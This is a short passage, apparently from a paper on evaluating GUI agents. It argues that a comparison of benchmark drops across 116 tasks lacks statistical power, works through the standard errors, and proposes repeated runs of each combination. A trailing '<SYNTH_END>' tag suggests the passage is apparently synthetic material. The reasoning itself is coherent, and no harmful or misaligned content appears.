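The test would need more data than either benchmark collected. If 30% of 116 tasks change outcome between two versions, a net drop has a standard error of about five points, and the difference between two independent net drops has a standard error of about seven. A true difference of 15 points would be only about two standard errors, and an effect of the size that GUI-Perturbed found for zoom would be too small to detect. Running each of the four combinations several times would reduce the error from chance variation between runs and provide the baseline that the action difference rate lacks.
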